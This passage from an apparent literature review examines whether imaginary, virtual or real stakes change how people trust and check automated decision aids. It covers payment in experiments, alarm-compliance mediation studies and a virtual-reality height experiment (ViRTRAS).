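A comparison of virtual and real stakes therefore depends on which real stakes the researchers choose. A bonus of 12 cents per correct answer, as in the hotel review experiment, might have a different effect from a bonus of €12, and the effect may not increase linearly with the amount. Even if people check as often for virtual points as for a few cents, the points may still be a poor substitute for a loss that would matter to someone at work.

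### Should researchers always pay?

Experimental economists almost have to pay their participants. Hertwig and Ortmann wrote in 2001 that those who do not "can count on not getting their results published". One argument for paying is that money makes people think more carefully, which makes their answers less noisy. Another is that it outweighs other motives, such as wanting to please the researcher or look good.

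Janas and colleagues found behaviour that fits the second argument. They asked participants to think of a number from 1 to 10, showed them a random number and asked whether the two matched. Answering yes was worth $20 and answering no $10. If everyone were honest, about 10% would report a match, but 19% reported one when the money was imaginary and 31% when it was real. Participants also chose to compete against someone else for their pay more often when it was imaginary (57% against 48%). The researchers suggest that people like to appear honest and competitive when doing so costs them no money.

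Many psychologists reply that participants are already motivated and that payment may displace their interest in the task. Kahneman and Tversky defended imaginary choices in 1979, arguing that laboratory gambles are small and repetitive, while people "often know how they would behave in actual situations of choice". Holt and Laury's results are evidence against people knowing this when the sums are large. Evidence from the dictator game weakens the argument that imaginary choices are noisier, because they were less spread out than real ones and clustered around an even split.

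Economists have begun to reconsider the rule that experiments must pay participants. The journal *Experimental Economics*, which normally requires payment, invited papers for a special issue on whether payment matters, citing the meta-analysis of delayed rewards. Gneezy argues that researchers should decide case by case whether to pay.

Fitzgerald objects that most of the evidence for dropping payment answers the wrong question. It shows whether imaginary money changes the average result, whereas most modern experiments measure the effect of some treatment. An invented example with overreliance rates shows how the two can differ:

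| Interface | Real stakes | Imaginary stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 40% |
| New | 30% | 20% |
| Average of both | 30% | 30% |

The new interface appears to cut overreliance by 20 percentage points under imaginary stakes and does nothing under real ones. The averages for the two kinds of stakes are identical, so a researcher who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that the stakes did not matter. Finding the difference requires varying both the interface and the stakes in the same experiment.

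Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment. In a dictator game with €5, making the money imaginary raised giving by more than nine percentage points. It also changed the estimated effect of the game's wording by an even larger amount, in the opposite direction, but this estimate was very imprecise. In the Nairobi experiment, students first compared the answer to a question with an arbitrary number and then estimated the answer. Their estimates were about six points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) without payment, but the effect of the arbitrary number did not differ significantly. Everyone answered the unpaid question first, so practice could have contributed to the six-point difference.

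Paying only some participants is a cheaper compromise, and Fitzgerald recommends that journals accept it, but the evidence is mixed. In the £5 dictator game, a one-in-ten chance of payment worked no better than imaginary money. Janas and colleagues also paid only one participant in ten, yet their paid group behaved very differently from the unpaid one. With those odds, the extra $10 for reporting a match was worth at most $1 on average, so a payment can be effective even when its expected value is low.

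### What carries over to decision aids

Checking an aid takes effort, so the experiments on effort are the most relevant in this literature. They suggest that people who face an imaginary penalty will check more than people who face none but less than people who face a real one, even if the imaginary penalty is increased. The results from the reasoning problems in Nairobi suggest that even a large real penalty may not reduce overreliance if people cannot recognise wrong advice when they check it.

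The results on generosity are less relevant because people playing a trust game may send money partly out of kindness, while a decision aid gains nothing when someone follows its advice. The wish to look good could still matter, possibly in the opposite direction to the one usually expected. A participant who wants to seem conscientious might open student records that a busy support officer would skip.

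Few of these experiments let participants experience a virtual outcome. Holt and Laury came closest, because they played out the imaginary lotteries, and a participant could learn that they had "won" $77 that they would never receive. People still responded differently to large imaginary prizes than to cash. But a line on a results sheet is a very weak virtual outcome, so the finding may not extend to a simulated crash or a patient who visibly gets worse.

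These comparisons also didn't involve advice from a machine. Economists study trust in AI, but mostly with paid participants. Irlenbusch's survey takes its core evidence from experiments with incentives, and includes work from neighbouring fields when it meets standards such as paying participants and not deceiving them. These studies show how people use AI when money is at stake, but without an unpaid group for comparison, they can't show how much the money matters.

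## What happens when automation experiments add a described danger or a small penalty?

Researchers who study automation can put something at stake in two simple ways. They can create a virtual stake by changing the task's fictional cover story so that a mistake would endanger someone in it. They can also tell participants that they will lose some of their own time or money if they perform poorly, which is a real stake if the researchers carry out the threat. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a review, found limited research on the subject but concluded that risk affects whether people depend on automation.

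### Described dangers

Perkins and colleagues (2010) gave people an automated driving-route planner and varied the road hazards described in the cover story. Participants relied on the planner less when the described risk was high.

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), 40 participants chose routes for a military convoy. A human adviser recommended a route, and an automated map supplied its own information. Three scenarios described a low, moderate or high potential for attack. As the threat rose, participants followed the human adviser less, which suggests that they relied more on the map. However, they did not report different intentions to rely on the adviser and the map.

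These results need not conflict, because the participants faced different choices. In the convoy task, two sources could disagree, so relying less on one usually meant relying more on the other. Perkins's participants had no rival adviser. The tools also differed, in that the planner recommended a decision while the map mainly displayed information that participants could weigh for themselves. Using the map was therefore closer to checking than to taking advice. Someone who becomes more careful as danger rises might well both second-guess a planner and prefer an inspectable map to an adviser they cannot question.

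The convoy result also has a simpler explanation. The adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-threat scenario the recommended route always contradicted the record of earlier attacks. Even a participant who felt no danger and only wanted to pick the right route would have had good reason to ignore the adviser in that scenario.

In the simple model of checking, a described danger can raise L, the loss from acting on wrong advice, but it can also raise p, the chance that the advice is wrong. Only L reflects the stakes. The road hazards may have raised both, since a dangerous road makes a bad route more harmful and also gives a planner more to get wrong. A cover story would isolate the stakes better if it kept the routes, the attack record and the advice the same and changed only what the convoy was carrying, for example from spare tyres to wounded soldiers.

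*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) gave a version of the convoy task to 126 undergraduates, who took part online for course credit. The map showed where bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active, and it implicitly favoured the route with the least of both. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route. Each student chose a route once and then answered questions about trust, workload and risk.

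The researchers asked students a single question about how risky the situation was, without varying the danger, and compared their answers with their trust. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (β = .23, so trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation of perceived risk), but perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* appears to be a second analysis of the same students, in which Pearson, Welk and colleagues looked at the routes they chose. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant, and neither perceived risk nor workload significantly predicted the choice.

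Pearson and colleagues offer only weak evidence against Lyons and Stokes's finding, although they present their own as contrary to it. Students rated the risk after choosing a route, so finding the officer convincing may have made them see the city as more dangerous, rather than the perceived danger making the officer more convincing. And Lyons and Stokes measured which source people followed, not how much they trusted each one.

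In a newer experiment, Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) varied the described risk. According to Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, high risk lowered trust in advice from an AI system relative to advice from a human, and it affected the trust people reported more than their actual reliance. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky settings and observed that in several the risk existed only in the framing.

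The results of these experiments differ on whether danger pushes people towards the human or the machine, but in all of them attitudes and behaviour responded differently. In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, behaviour shifted while stated intentions did not. In the other two, stated trust varied more clearly than behaviour. A researcher who had measured only attitudes or only behaviour could have reached a different conclusion about whether the cover story worked.

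### Described stakes without a decision

Some studies measure only what people say about a system in a described situation. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, people read scenarios and rated how far they would trust the car. They trusted it less on a fast expressway than on slower local roads, a statistically very clear difference (t = −11.22). But each person rated several scenarios, which made the contrast between the roads easy to notice. Fast traffic may also be harder for the car to handle, in which case the chance of failure (p) and the size of the loss (L) again rise together.

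Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked each of 364 people recruited online to imagine being either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. Everyone saw an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups it made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either serious or minor, and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Their pay did not depend on their answers.

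Overall, trust did not differ significantly between the military and social media settings. The severity of the mistake had a modest effect. Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. Some participants evidently thought about what the error would have meant outside the survey, including one who wrote that it "could have ended lives".

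The researchers conclude that the military setting made people less forgiving. A serious error at the end lowered trust by a significant 0.85 points in that setting, compared with no error, and by a nonsignificant 0.55 points in the social media setting. But this does not show that the two settings differ. The difference between the drops is 0.30 points, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.8, which includes zero. The social media drop was not significant largely because the researchers corrected for many comparisons. If they corrected for all 120 pairs among their 16 groups, as the figures suggest, its p-value before correction was about .003.

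Freel and colleagues therefore offer good evidence that people trust an AI system somewhat less when its imaginary mistake has worse imaginary consequences, even if they receive flat pay. Their evidence that the higher-stakes setting itself mattered is much weaker. They did not measure reliance, so it is unclear whether participants who gave lower ratings would have checked the next classification more carefully.

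### The threat of a longer session

A penalty can put the participant, rather than a character in the story, at risk. *How Can I Trust You?* reports that many driving simulator studies include money to ensure that some risk is present. Other researchers threaten to waste the participant's time.

Sato and colleagues (2020) used a simple flight simulator. Their 40 participants had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching four engine gauges. A warning light helped with the gauges, but 6 of every 20 warnings were false. The researchers told only half of the participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, and never enforced this penalty.

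Participants who heard the threat did feel more at risk. They averaged 44 on a perceived-risk scale from 5 to 60, while the rest averaged 30, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. But the "low-risk" group still felt some risk, since its average was close to the middle of the scale even though its members faced no penalty. Perhaps they did not want to look incompetent, or perhaps the questionnaire measures how hard a task seems as well as its possible consequences.

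Even so, the threat had no clear overall effect on trust, workload, where people looked, how fast they responded or how many errors they made. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. After two exclusions, each group had 19 people, and a conventional test on groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. For errors and for the speed of responses to genuine warnings, they favoured no effect by ratios between 1.4 and 2.2 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way.

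The one exception was that, in the more demanding version of the joystick task, participants under threat rated the warning system's performance higher than the others did (48.5 against 42.8). The two groups gave similar ratings in the easier version (45.2 and 46.3). This result is hard to interpret because participants did not find the supposedly more demanding version any harder.

The results may be weak because repeating an experiment is only an inconvenience, and some researchers have since used virtual heights to create something closer to physical danger. Researchers could also make the loss larger. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 30 people each received $50 before a seven-minute air defence simulation. Participants who scored below a set level could lose $10 in one group and $40 in the other. Each participant guarded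 one zone with four drones, while an autonomous teammate guarded a second zone with four more.

Participants could step in and destroy enemies in the teammate's zone, but the scoring discouraged it, because they gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed one of the more dangerous enemies there and only 30 if they did it themselves. Those who could lose $40 still stepped in more often. They let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that high stakes may lead people to rely on automation too little and give themselves unnecessary work.

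This is the clearest change in behaviour among the experiments with penalties, and it came with the largest penalty. But both groups could lose real money, so the result concerns the size of a real loss and doesn't show what effect a virtual loss would have. The finding also may not be robust. In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation on the same question supervised by Shaw, Satterfield (2016) found across two studies that experiencing automation failures during training lowered trust, but the results on whether higher risk does too were mixed.

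### Alarm compliance and alarm reliance

A penalty might also make people act more on their trust and less on habit or convenience, even if it doesn't change average behaviour. The main evidence for this comes from experiments with alarms.

An alarm is a simple decision aid that can fail in two ways. It can go off when there is no fault (a false alarm) or stay silent during a real one (a miss). Researchers therefore distinguish alarm compliance, which is responding when the alarm goes off, from alarm reliance, which is continuing with other work while it is silent. Both count as reliance in the broader sense of acting on an aid's output.

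An operator can trust an alarm's warnings and its silence to different degrees. If an alarm often goes off for nothing, the operator has reason to ignore it when it sounds, but its silence may still be a good sign that all is well. If an alarm often misses faults, the operator has reason to keep watching the gauges while it is silent, but should still respond when it sounds.

In Chancey and Handley's (2016) *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while attending to an alarm. Each person used a 90% reliable version of the alarm and a 60% reliable one. The alarm's mistakes were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. The rate of false alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and the rate of misses affected reliance but not compliance.

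Chancey and Handley doubted other researchers' explanation for such results, which was that there are two types of trust, one in the alarm's signals and one in its silence. They argued that trust shapes behaviour only under certain conditions. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, sets out these conditions. The operator must face a noticeable choice about whether to depend on the alarm, and must recognise a risk in not depending on it. A sounding alarm presents such a choice, but silence does not, because the operator can just carry on.

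To test the effect of risk, the researchers told half the participants that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra pay. The other half received no such warning.

### How mediation works

The researchers needed to know whether alarm errors changed behaviour by changing trust, or in some other way. Psychologists call the first possibility mediation: one thing affects a second, which in turn affects a third. A mediation analysis estimates two links. The first, usually called *a*, is the effect of the errors on trust. The second, *b*, is how strongly trust predicts behaviour among people whose alarms make the same number of errors. Multiplying them gives the part of the effect that runs through trust:

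indirect effect = a × b

Suppose that reducing false alarms raises compliance by 25 percentage points and trust by 2 points on a questionnaire, and that each extra point of trust goes with 5 percentage points more compliance. Trust then accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 of the 25 points. The other 15 have some other cause, perhaps that operators counted how often the alarm was right.

Now suppose that people with nothing to lose form the same attitude but hardly act on it, so that each point of trust goes with only half a percentage point of compliance. The indirect effect drops to 1 percentage point. The total effect could still be 25 percentage points, and average trust and average compliance could be the same in both groups. A researcher comparing averages would conclude that the stakes made no difference, even though they had changed how well trust predicted behaviour.

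Chancey and Handley measured three components of trust from Lee and See's theory: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). In the high-risk group, trust in the alarm's purpose mediated an effect of false alarms on compliance, and trust in its process mediated an effect on reliance, but neither form of mediation appeared in the low-risk group.

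Two earlier experiments that did not vary risk are consistent with this. Bustamante (2009) found little evidence that trust mediated the effect of an alarm's characteristics on people's responses. A year later, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation by trust. Together, the three studies suggest that trust predicts behaviour only when people have something to lose. If so, a trust questionnaire from an experiment without stakes could poorly predict what the same people would do at work.

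### Does trust matter only under risk?

Chancey and Handley derived the argument from a theory of trust, and they compared the two risk groups within one task, so differences between laboratories cannot explain their result. But the other evidence supports the argument less well than it first appears to.

Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment involved a financial risk but did not vary it. The 56 participants monitored a simulated chemical plant for a basic payment of €7 and a bonus of up to €8, so more than half of what they could earn depended on performance. They gained 2 points for each correct decision about an alarm or its absence and lost 2 for each wrong one. If a real outcome were enough to make people act on their trust, these participants should have done so.

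Trust might also have played little part for other reasons. Participants could not check an alarm against any other information, and they had practised on 100 cases with feedback on their mistakes, so they had a fair idea how often the alarm was right. With those payoffs, the best policy was to respond to every alarm if more than half were genuine. People whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to more than nine in ten of them. With less accurate alarms, participants responded about as often as they believed the alarm to be right, although ignoring every alarm would have earned them more.

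Trust ratings were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time and somewhat higher for alarms that were nearly always wrong. Participants may have rated how predictable an alarm was, since they could reliably do the opposite of what an alarm indicated if it was wrong nine times in ten. If so, high trust went with responding to the alarm in some groups and ignoring it in others, and a standard mediation analysis would tend to miss trust's influence.

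The published correlations allow a rough calculation of how much could have run through trust. Perceived reliability correlated at .65 with how often people responded and at .30 with trust, while trust correlated at .35 with responding. With perceived reliability held constant, the link between trust and responding is

b = (.35 − .30 × .65) ÷ (1 − .30²) ≈ .17

The indirect effect is then .30 × .17 ≈ .05, about 8% of the total of .65. But with only 56 people, the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from about −.04 to .38. The experiment provides no evidence that trust mattered much, but a moderate role is still possible.

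*The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015) reports a contrary result. In a similar task, 44 people flew a simulated aircraft with an alarm that was 90% or 60% reliable. The published summary mentions no threat or other risk manipulation, yet trust accounted for part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the alarm, though not on how quickly they reacted.

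| Study | People | What participants could lose | Did trust carry the effect of the alarm's properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bustamante (2009) | Not given here | Risk not varied | Little evidence |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 56 | Bonus of up to €8 | No |
| Chancey and colleagues | 44 | No penalty mentioned | Partly, for agreement |
| Chancey and Handley, low-risk group | 44 | No penalty threatened | No, for any component |
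| Chancey and Handley, high-risk group | 44 | Time, if they performed badly | Yes, for some components |

Trust also predicts behaviour in some AI advice studies that involve no stakes. In the student support experiment, for example, reported trust correlated weakly but clearly with agreement. This makes it hard to defend the claim that trust guides behaviour only under risk. It is still plausible that trust guides behaviour more strongly when people have something to lose, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from Chancey and Handley's comparison of two groups.

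That comparison had only 44 people in each group, too few to settle the question. If trust and compliance correlated at .45 in the high-risk group and .15 in the low-risk group, the first correlation would be significant and the second would not, but the difference between them would not be significant either (p ≈ .13). A study would need about 144 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

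With three components of trust and two kinds of behaviour, false alarms could have had an indirect effect by six routes in each group, and only two stood out. The theory predicted that trust would matter more under risk, but it is less obvious why purpose should drive compliance while process drives reliance, particularly since false alarms had no overall effect on reliance. Another sample might produce a different pair.

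The researchers randomly assigned people to alarms and risk groups, but they could not assign them a level of trust. People who pay closer attention might both judge the alarm better and respond to it more appropriately, in which case the effects of attention would look like effects of trust. A threatened penalty could easily make people pay more attention.

Comparing results across the alarm experiments is even riskier because they used different tasks, scales and measures of trust, and Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had no way to check an alarm. Any of these differences could explain why trust mattered in one laboratory and not in another. To separate the effects of a penalty and the ability to check alarms, researchers would have to vary both within one task.

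The penalty in Chancey and Handley's experiment was a threat to participants' own time. Participants who believed the threat expected a real outcome, whether or not the penalty was imposed. None of the alarm experiments included a group that faced a danger only within the cover story, so they don't show whether a virtual loss would also make people act on their trust.

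## Does a simulated fall in virtual reality change how people check an automated aid?

Virtual reality lets researchers put participants' own bodies in apparent danger without exposing them to harm. Hoesterey and Onnasch built the Virtual Reality Testbed for Risk and Automation Studies (ViRTRAS), in which participants who act on a wrong diagnosis can fall from a height. The fall is a virtual outcome, because the participant stands on a laboratory floor throughout and loses no money. But it threatens the participant rather than a character in a cover story, and it resembles the danger a pilot faces more closely than the threat of a longer session does.

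### How ViRTRAS works

Participants wear a headset and play the operator of a communications station on another planet. Objects called information clouds travel through tall transparent masts and sometimes freeze. The operator rides to the frozen cloud in a capsule the size of a small lift, extends a ramp, walks out along it and resets the cloud by hand. Participants physically walk across the laboratory to move along the ramp.

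The planet's atmosphere has seven possible states, and six of them damage the ramp. Before stepping out, the operator has to identify the current state and, if it is harmful, coat the ramp with the matching protective alloy. A control panel shows electricity, temperature, radiation and acidity, and the pattern of abnormal readings identifies the state. If the ramp has the wrong coating, it starts to crack, with visible and audible warnings. An operator who does not get back to the capsule in time falls for a second and a half, and the scene fades to white before they reach the ground.

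An automated aid helps with the diagnosis. Hoesterey and Onnasch compared two versions:

| | Partial aid | Full aid |
|---|---|---|
| What it reports | Whether something is wrong, and whether the cause is chemical or energetic | The exact state of the atmosphere, and which liquids to mix for the alloy |
| Harmful states left to tell apart | Three | None |
| Readings the operator must open when something is wrong | Two, to reach a diagnosis | None to finish the task, but two to confirm the diagnosis |

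Researchers call the first kind information automation and the second decision automation. Only people with decision automation can skip checking and still have an answer. Earlier studies found that people check less when an aid gives them a finished answer, and this finding is a common argument against automating decisions in dangerous work.

Greater height makes the potential loss feel larger without making the advice more likely to be wrong, because only the length of the fall changes and the diagnosis stays equally difficult. The dangers described in earlier cover stories raised both the felt loss and the chance of wrong advice.

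*Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (2021) first tested whether height made people feel at risk. It reported medium to large effects on both subjective and objective measures, all indicating greater perceived risk at the higher altitude. This manipulation check showed that participants felt the difference, but it did not show that they would treat an aid differently because of it.

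### The main experiment

In the main experiment, published in 2023, each participant worked with one of the two aids at both heights, 0.5 metres and 70 metres. They completed eight blocks of four rounds, and the height alternated from block to block. About half of each group started at 0.5 metres. Participants chose either €15 or course credit as compensation. During each round they also had to listen for their operator number and pull a trigger when a voice called it.

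The aid never made a mistake, but the researchers did not tell participants this. They described the aid as very reliable but told participants always to verify its diagnosis for their own safety. They measured checking as the share of the necessary readings that a participant opened. Someone who opened one of the two readings needed to confirm a diagnosis scored 50% for that round. Confirming an all-clear required opening all four readings.

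The analysis included 65 of the 82 people who came, 31 with the partial aid and 34 with the full one. They rated the ramp as much riskier at 70 metres, though their ratings at that height were not extreme. The effect of height had a partial eta squared of .51 on a single question and .28 on a longer questionnaire. Partial eta squared runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally call .14 large.

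Height also changed how much people checked, but by less (.10). Almost all of the change came from people with the full aid, who opened more readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. People with the partial aid checked about as much at both heights, so the gap between the two groups was smaller at 70 metres. The table shows this gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

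| | 0.5 metres | 70 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in checking | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Gap in time taken to decide | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Average length of a round, full aid | 38.7 seconds | 42.6 seconds |
| Average length of a round, partial aid | 54.2 seconds | 55.9 seconds |

The researchers had expected the gap to disappear at 70 metres, but it shrank by only about a quarter and was still clearly significant. The evidence that it shrank is weaker than the evidence that it existed. The test of whether height reduced the gap was just significant for checking (p ≈ .045) and just missed significance for decision time (p = .051). Based on the published figures, the effect of height on checking was about half a standard deviation larger with the full aid than with the partial one (95% confidence interval from almost zero to about one).

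### Why trust stayed the same

Participants reported about the same trust in their aid at both heights, although the researchers did not test for equivalence, so a small change is possible. We would expect similar trust under the simple model because the aid worked equally well at half a metre and at 70 metres. People had no reason to think it more likely to be wrong at the greater height, although they had reason to mind more if it was.

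A driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?* gave a different result. Forty people used a simulated self-driving car while watching videos on a tablet. Average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 on a low-risk drive to 3.8 on a high-risk one. On the high-risk drive, people also took over the controls more often (3.3 times against 1.3) and spent less time looking at the tablet (27% against 42%). But that drive combined heavy rain, a threat to withhold half the participant's pay and a car that repeatedly drifted towards the lane marking. The drifting gave people a good reason to trust the car less, whatever the stakes. Everyone also drove the low-risk route first, so the order could have contributed.

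The two experiments suggest that trust depends on how well the aid seems to work, while checking also depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be. If so, a trust questionnaire is a poor way to detect whether a study's stakes had any effect, and in ViRTRAS it would have shown no effect.

Lower stated trust also did not go with more checking when the two aids were compared. Early in the experiment, people with the full aid trusted it less than people with the partial aid trusted theirs, yet they checked less. They may have trusted it less because its finished diagnosis made them feel like supervisors who ought to be sceptical, while the partial aid seemed like a helpful tool. People with the partial aid had to open readings to diagnose a fault, however much they trusted the aid. By the end, both groups reported similarly high trust.

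### What else could explain the change in checking?

Participants alternated between the two heights, which made the contrast obvious, and the researchers had told them to verify the diagnosis for their own safety. That instruction makes more sense on a ramp 70 metres up. Some people may have checked more there because they understood the experiment's purpose, rather than because the drop worried them.

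Height could also have made people generally more alert. The stable results with the partial aid do not rule this out, because the measure counted only the readings necessary for a conclusive diagnosis. Someone who already opened nearly all of those could not score much higher.

The researchers removed three people who never opened a reading in any round, despite being told to verify. These three relied on their aid most completely, even when facing a 70-metre fall. They probably had the full aid, since the partial aid left people without a diagnosis. If all three did, and height had no effect in the partial-aid group, putting them back would raise the p-value for the shrinking gap from about .045 to about .06. The result would be similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

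At the other extreme, the researchers excluded one person with a diagnosable phobia of heights, and another left after first seeing the 70-metre drop. The invitation's warning about heights may have put off others. The sample is therefore missing some of the people a virtual fall affects least and some of those it affects most.

### What happens as the fear fades

Perceived risk fell between the first and last blocks, mainly at 70 metres, where it had started higher. The earlier validation study found a similar decline. If fear were the only reason people checked, the difference in checking between the two heights should also have narrowed.

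The difference in checking between the two heights widened during the experiment. People with the full aid checked less and less over time, but the decline was much steeper at half a metre than at 70 metres, where there was no clear drop in the later blocks like the one at the low height.

The simple model can explain this, because participants were also learning that the aid was reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes 5 units of effort, and a fall feels like a loss of 50 units at the low height and 200 at the high one. At first, participants think the aid is wrong 15% of the time. The expected loss from skipping a check is then 7.5 units at the low height and 30 at the high one, so they check at both. Later, they think it is wrong only 4% of the time, and the high fall feels like a loss of only 150 units. The expected loss is now 2 units at the low height and 6 at the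 high one, so they check only at the high one.

In this example, height delays the decline in checking but does not prevent it. Once participants estimated the chance of an error at 2%, they would stop checking even at 70 metres. Each person in the experiment completed only 16 rounds at each height, far fewer than an operator would in a year at work. Because long periods in a headset are exhausting, the researchers suggest bringing the same people back for several sessions to see whether the effect of height lasts.

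### Have studies without risk overstated the problem?

Hoesterey and Onnasch conclude that earlier laboratory research may have overestimated how much decision automation harms checking in the real world. Participants in most of those studies had nothing to fear, much like people on the low ramp. If the gap in checking between the aids shrinks when people face a frightening virtual fall, it might shrink further when they face a real one.

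However, even the low ramp could break if the coating was wrong, dropping the participant half a metre. The experiment compared a large virtual danger with a small one, and no group faced zero danger. Earlier studies with no consequences might therefore have overstated the gap by more than a quarter, or by less if the mere possibility of falling made little difference.

A bigger difficulty is that reduced checking does harm only when the aid is wrong and the operator does not notice. This aid was always right, so skipping a check never caused a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers could not measure overreliance. People with the full aid made more correct diagnoses than people with the partial one, and made them faster. To find out whether the extra checks at 70 metres protect people, researchers would need an aid that sometimes fails. The checks might not help, because a frightened participant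 could open both readings and still misread them.

Real workplaces may also not resemble the high ramp. A pilot shares the danger with the passengers, but radiologists and loan officers are not physically harmed by their own errors. Even pilots work for years without an accident, so their fear has time to fade. Checking in real jobs could therefore be closer to that on the low ramp, in which case the earlier studies would be roughly right.

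The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the effect of a more complete aid on checking can depend on how dangerous an error seems. The researchers do not assume that danger is enough to make people check. They suggest that where an error could be catastrophic, designers might avoid aids that let people skip the check.

### Can a virtual danger make people act on their trust?

The alarm experiments left open whether a purely virtual loss could strengthen the link between trust and behaviour, as Chancey and Handley reported for a threat to participants' time. Hösterey, listed first on the ViRTRAS papers under a non-German spelling of the name, took up this question in a doctoral thesis, using mediation models to test whether trust explained the link between an aid's reliability and what people did. Only a single-question trust rating explained the link, and only under risk.

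This is the best evidence so far that a virtual danger can have the same effect as a real penalty in this respect. But like Chancey and Handley's result, it rests on an effect that was statistically significant in only one condition. Hösterey concludes that trust ratings predict behaviour only when there is risk, but the student support experiment casts doubt on this claim. Hösterey also warns that even under risk, these ratings are a limited substitute for observing what people do.

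### How virtual heights compare with real ones

Both conditions in ViRTRAS were virtual, so the experiment cannot show whether a real drop would have the same effect. Research on fear of heights can partly fill this gap, because it includes direct comparisons with real drops.

In *The reality of virtual reality*, one of the closest studies, Schöne, Kisker and colleagues (2023) sent 25 people up to 33 metres in the basket of a fire engine. Another 24 stood in a replica basket on unsteady ground, with a fan for wind, and saw the ride through a headset. A third group of 25 stood in the same replica and watched the ride on a large flat screen. Two kinds of brain wave associated with alertness and emotion were similar in the real and virtual rides but mostly different in the screen group. Changes in heart rhythm followed much the same pattern, although one of the two measures differed between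 the real and virtual rides at the highest point.

The similarity is less impressive than it looks because the test for it was lenient. Schöne and colleagues used equivalence tests for the brain waves, but they set the margin at the largest difference between the groups before the ride began. With that margin, their published results also list the flat screen as equivalent to the real ride for one kind of brain wave during the descent. A third kind of brain wave, which may reflect bodily sensation, differed between all three groups.

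The ride also did not frighten people much. Negative feelings did not differ between the groups, and the heart measures suggested that people on both the real and virtual rides were, if anything, relaxed. A firefighter stood beside them, and they only had to look around. The experiment therefore compared a real thrill with a virtual one, and the results may not extend to a danger that depends on the participant's own decision.

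The review *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance* (Huppert, Wuehr and Brandt, 2020) describes an experiment that exposed people to seven virtual heights between half a metre and 100 metres. Their posture and bodily arousal changed much as they do at real heights. Swaying and muscle stiffness increased up to about 20 metres and then levelled off. Anxiety kept rising to about 40 metres, or 70 metres in people with a phobia. In a much older study on a real building under construction, fear levelled off at about 20 metres.

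At 70 metres, most people are already as anxious as a virtual height will make them, so raising the ramp in ViRTRAS to 200 metres would probably not increase checking further. Larger imaginary prizes similarly did little to change people's choices between lotteries. The experiment therefore compared almost the weakest and strongest versions of this danger, and the differences it found are probably close to the largest that height alone can produce.

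Some reactions differ between virtual and real settings. In *Visual feedback-dependent modulation of arousal, postural control, and muscle stretch reflexes*, people swayed at a higher frequency at a virtual height than in the real room. But a leg reflex was about 40% weaker in virtual reality than in the room, at both low and high virtual heights. *Balance performance of healthy young individuals in real versus matched virtual environments*, a review, found that balance was at least partly worse in virtual reality in seven of ten studies.

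These headset effects distort the comparison between virtual and real heights more than the comparison between heights within ViRTRAS, where everyone wore a headset at both heights. They are a reason to expect virtual heights to have relative rather than absolute validity. A participant who is less steady on a virtual ramp than on a real one may also take longer to finish a round for reasons unrelated to the aid.

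Behaviour offers some evidence that virtual heights engage some of the same fear as real ones. Gromer, Madeira and colleagues (2018), in *Height Simulation in a Virtual Reality CAVE System*, reported high validity for a height simulation projected onto the surfaces of a room, based on what people said and did. In a trial with 70 people who feared heights, *Effectiveness of a stand-alone, smartphone-based virtual reality exposure app to reduce fear* tested whether practice with virtual heights helped on a real lookout tower. One hour of practice did not help, but after six more half-hour sessions at home, app users went further in the tower test than the control group (*d* = 1.3). The practice would not have carried over to the tower if virtual heights engaged none of the same fear. The result also suggests that fading extends beyond the headset, since people who got used to virtual heights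 became less wary of a real one.

Fear of a height can fade faster than the height's effect on behaviour. Huppert and colleagues report that anxiety and bodily arousal can subside quickly with repeated exposure, while changes in balance largely persist. Participants in ViRTRAS rated the high ramp as less risky over time but continued to check the aid more on it. The causes may differ, since balance is mostly automatic and checking is deliberate, but in both cases researchers who relied on a questionnaire about fear would overestimate how much the height's effect had faded.

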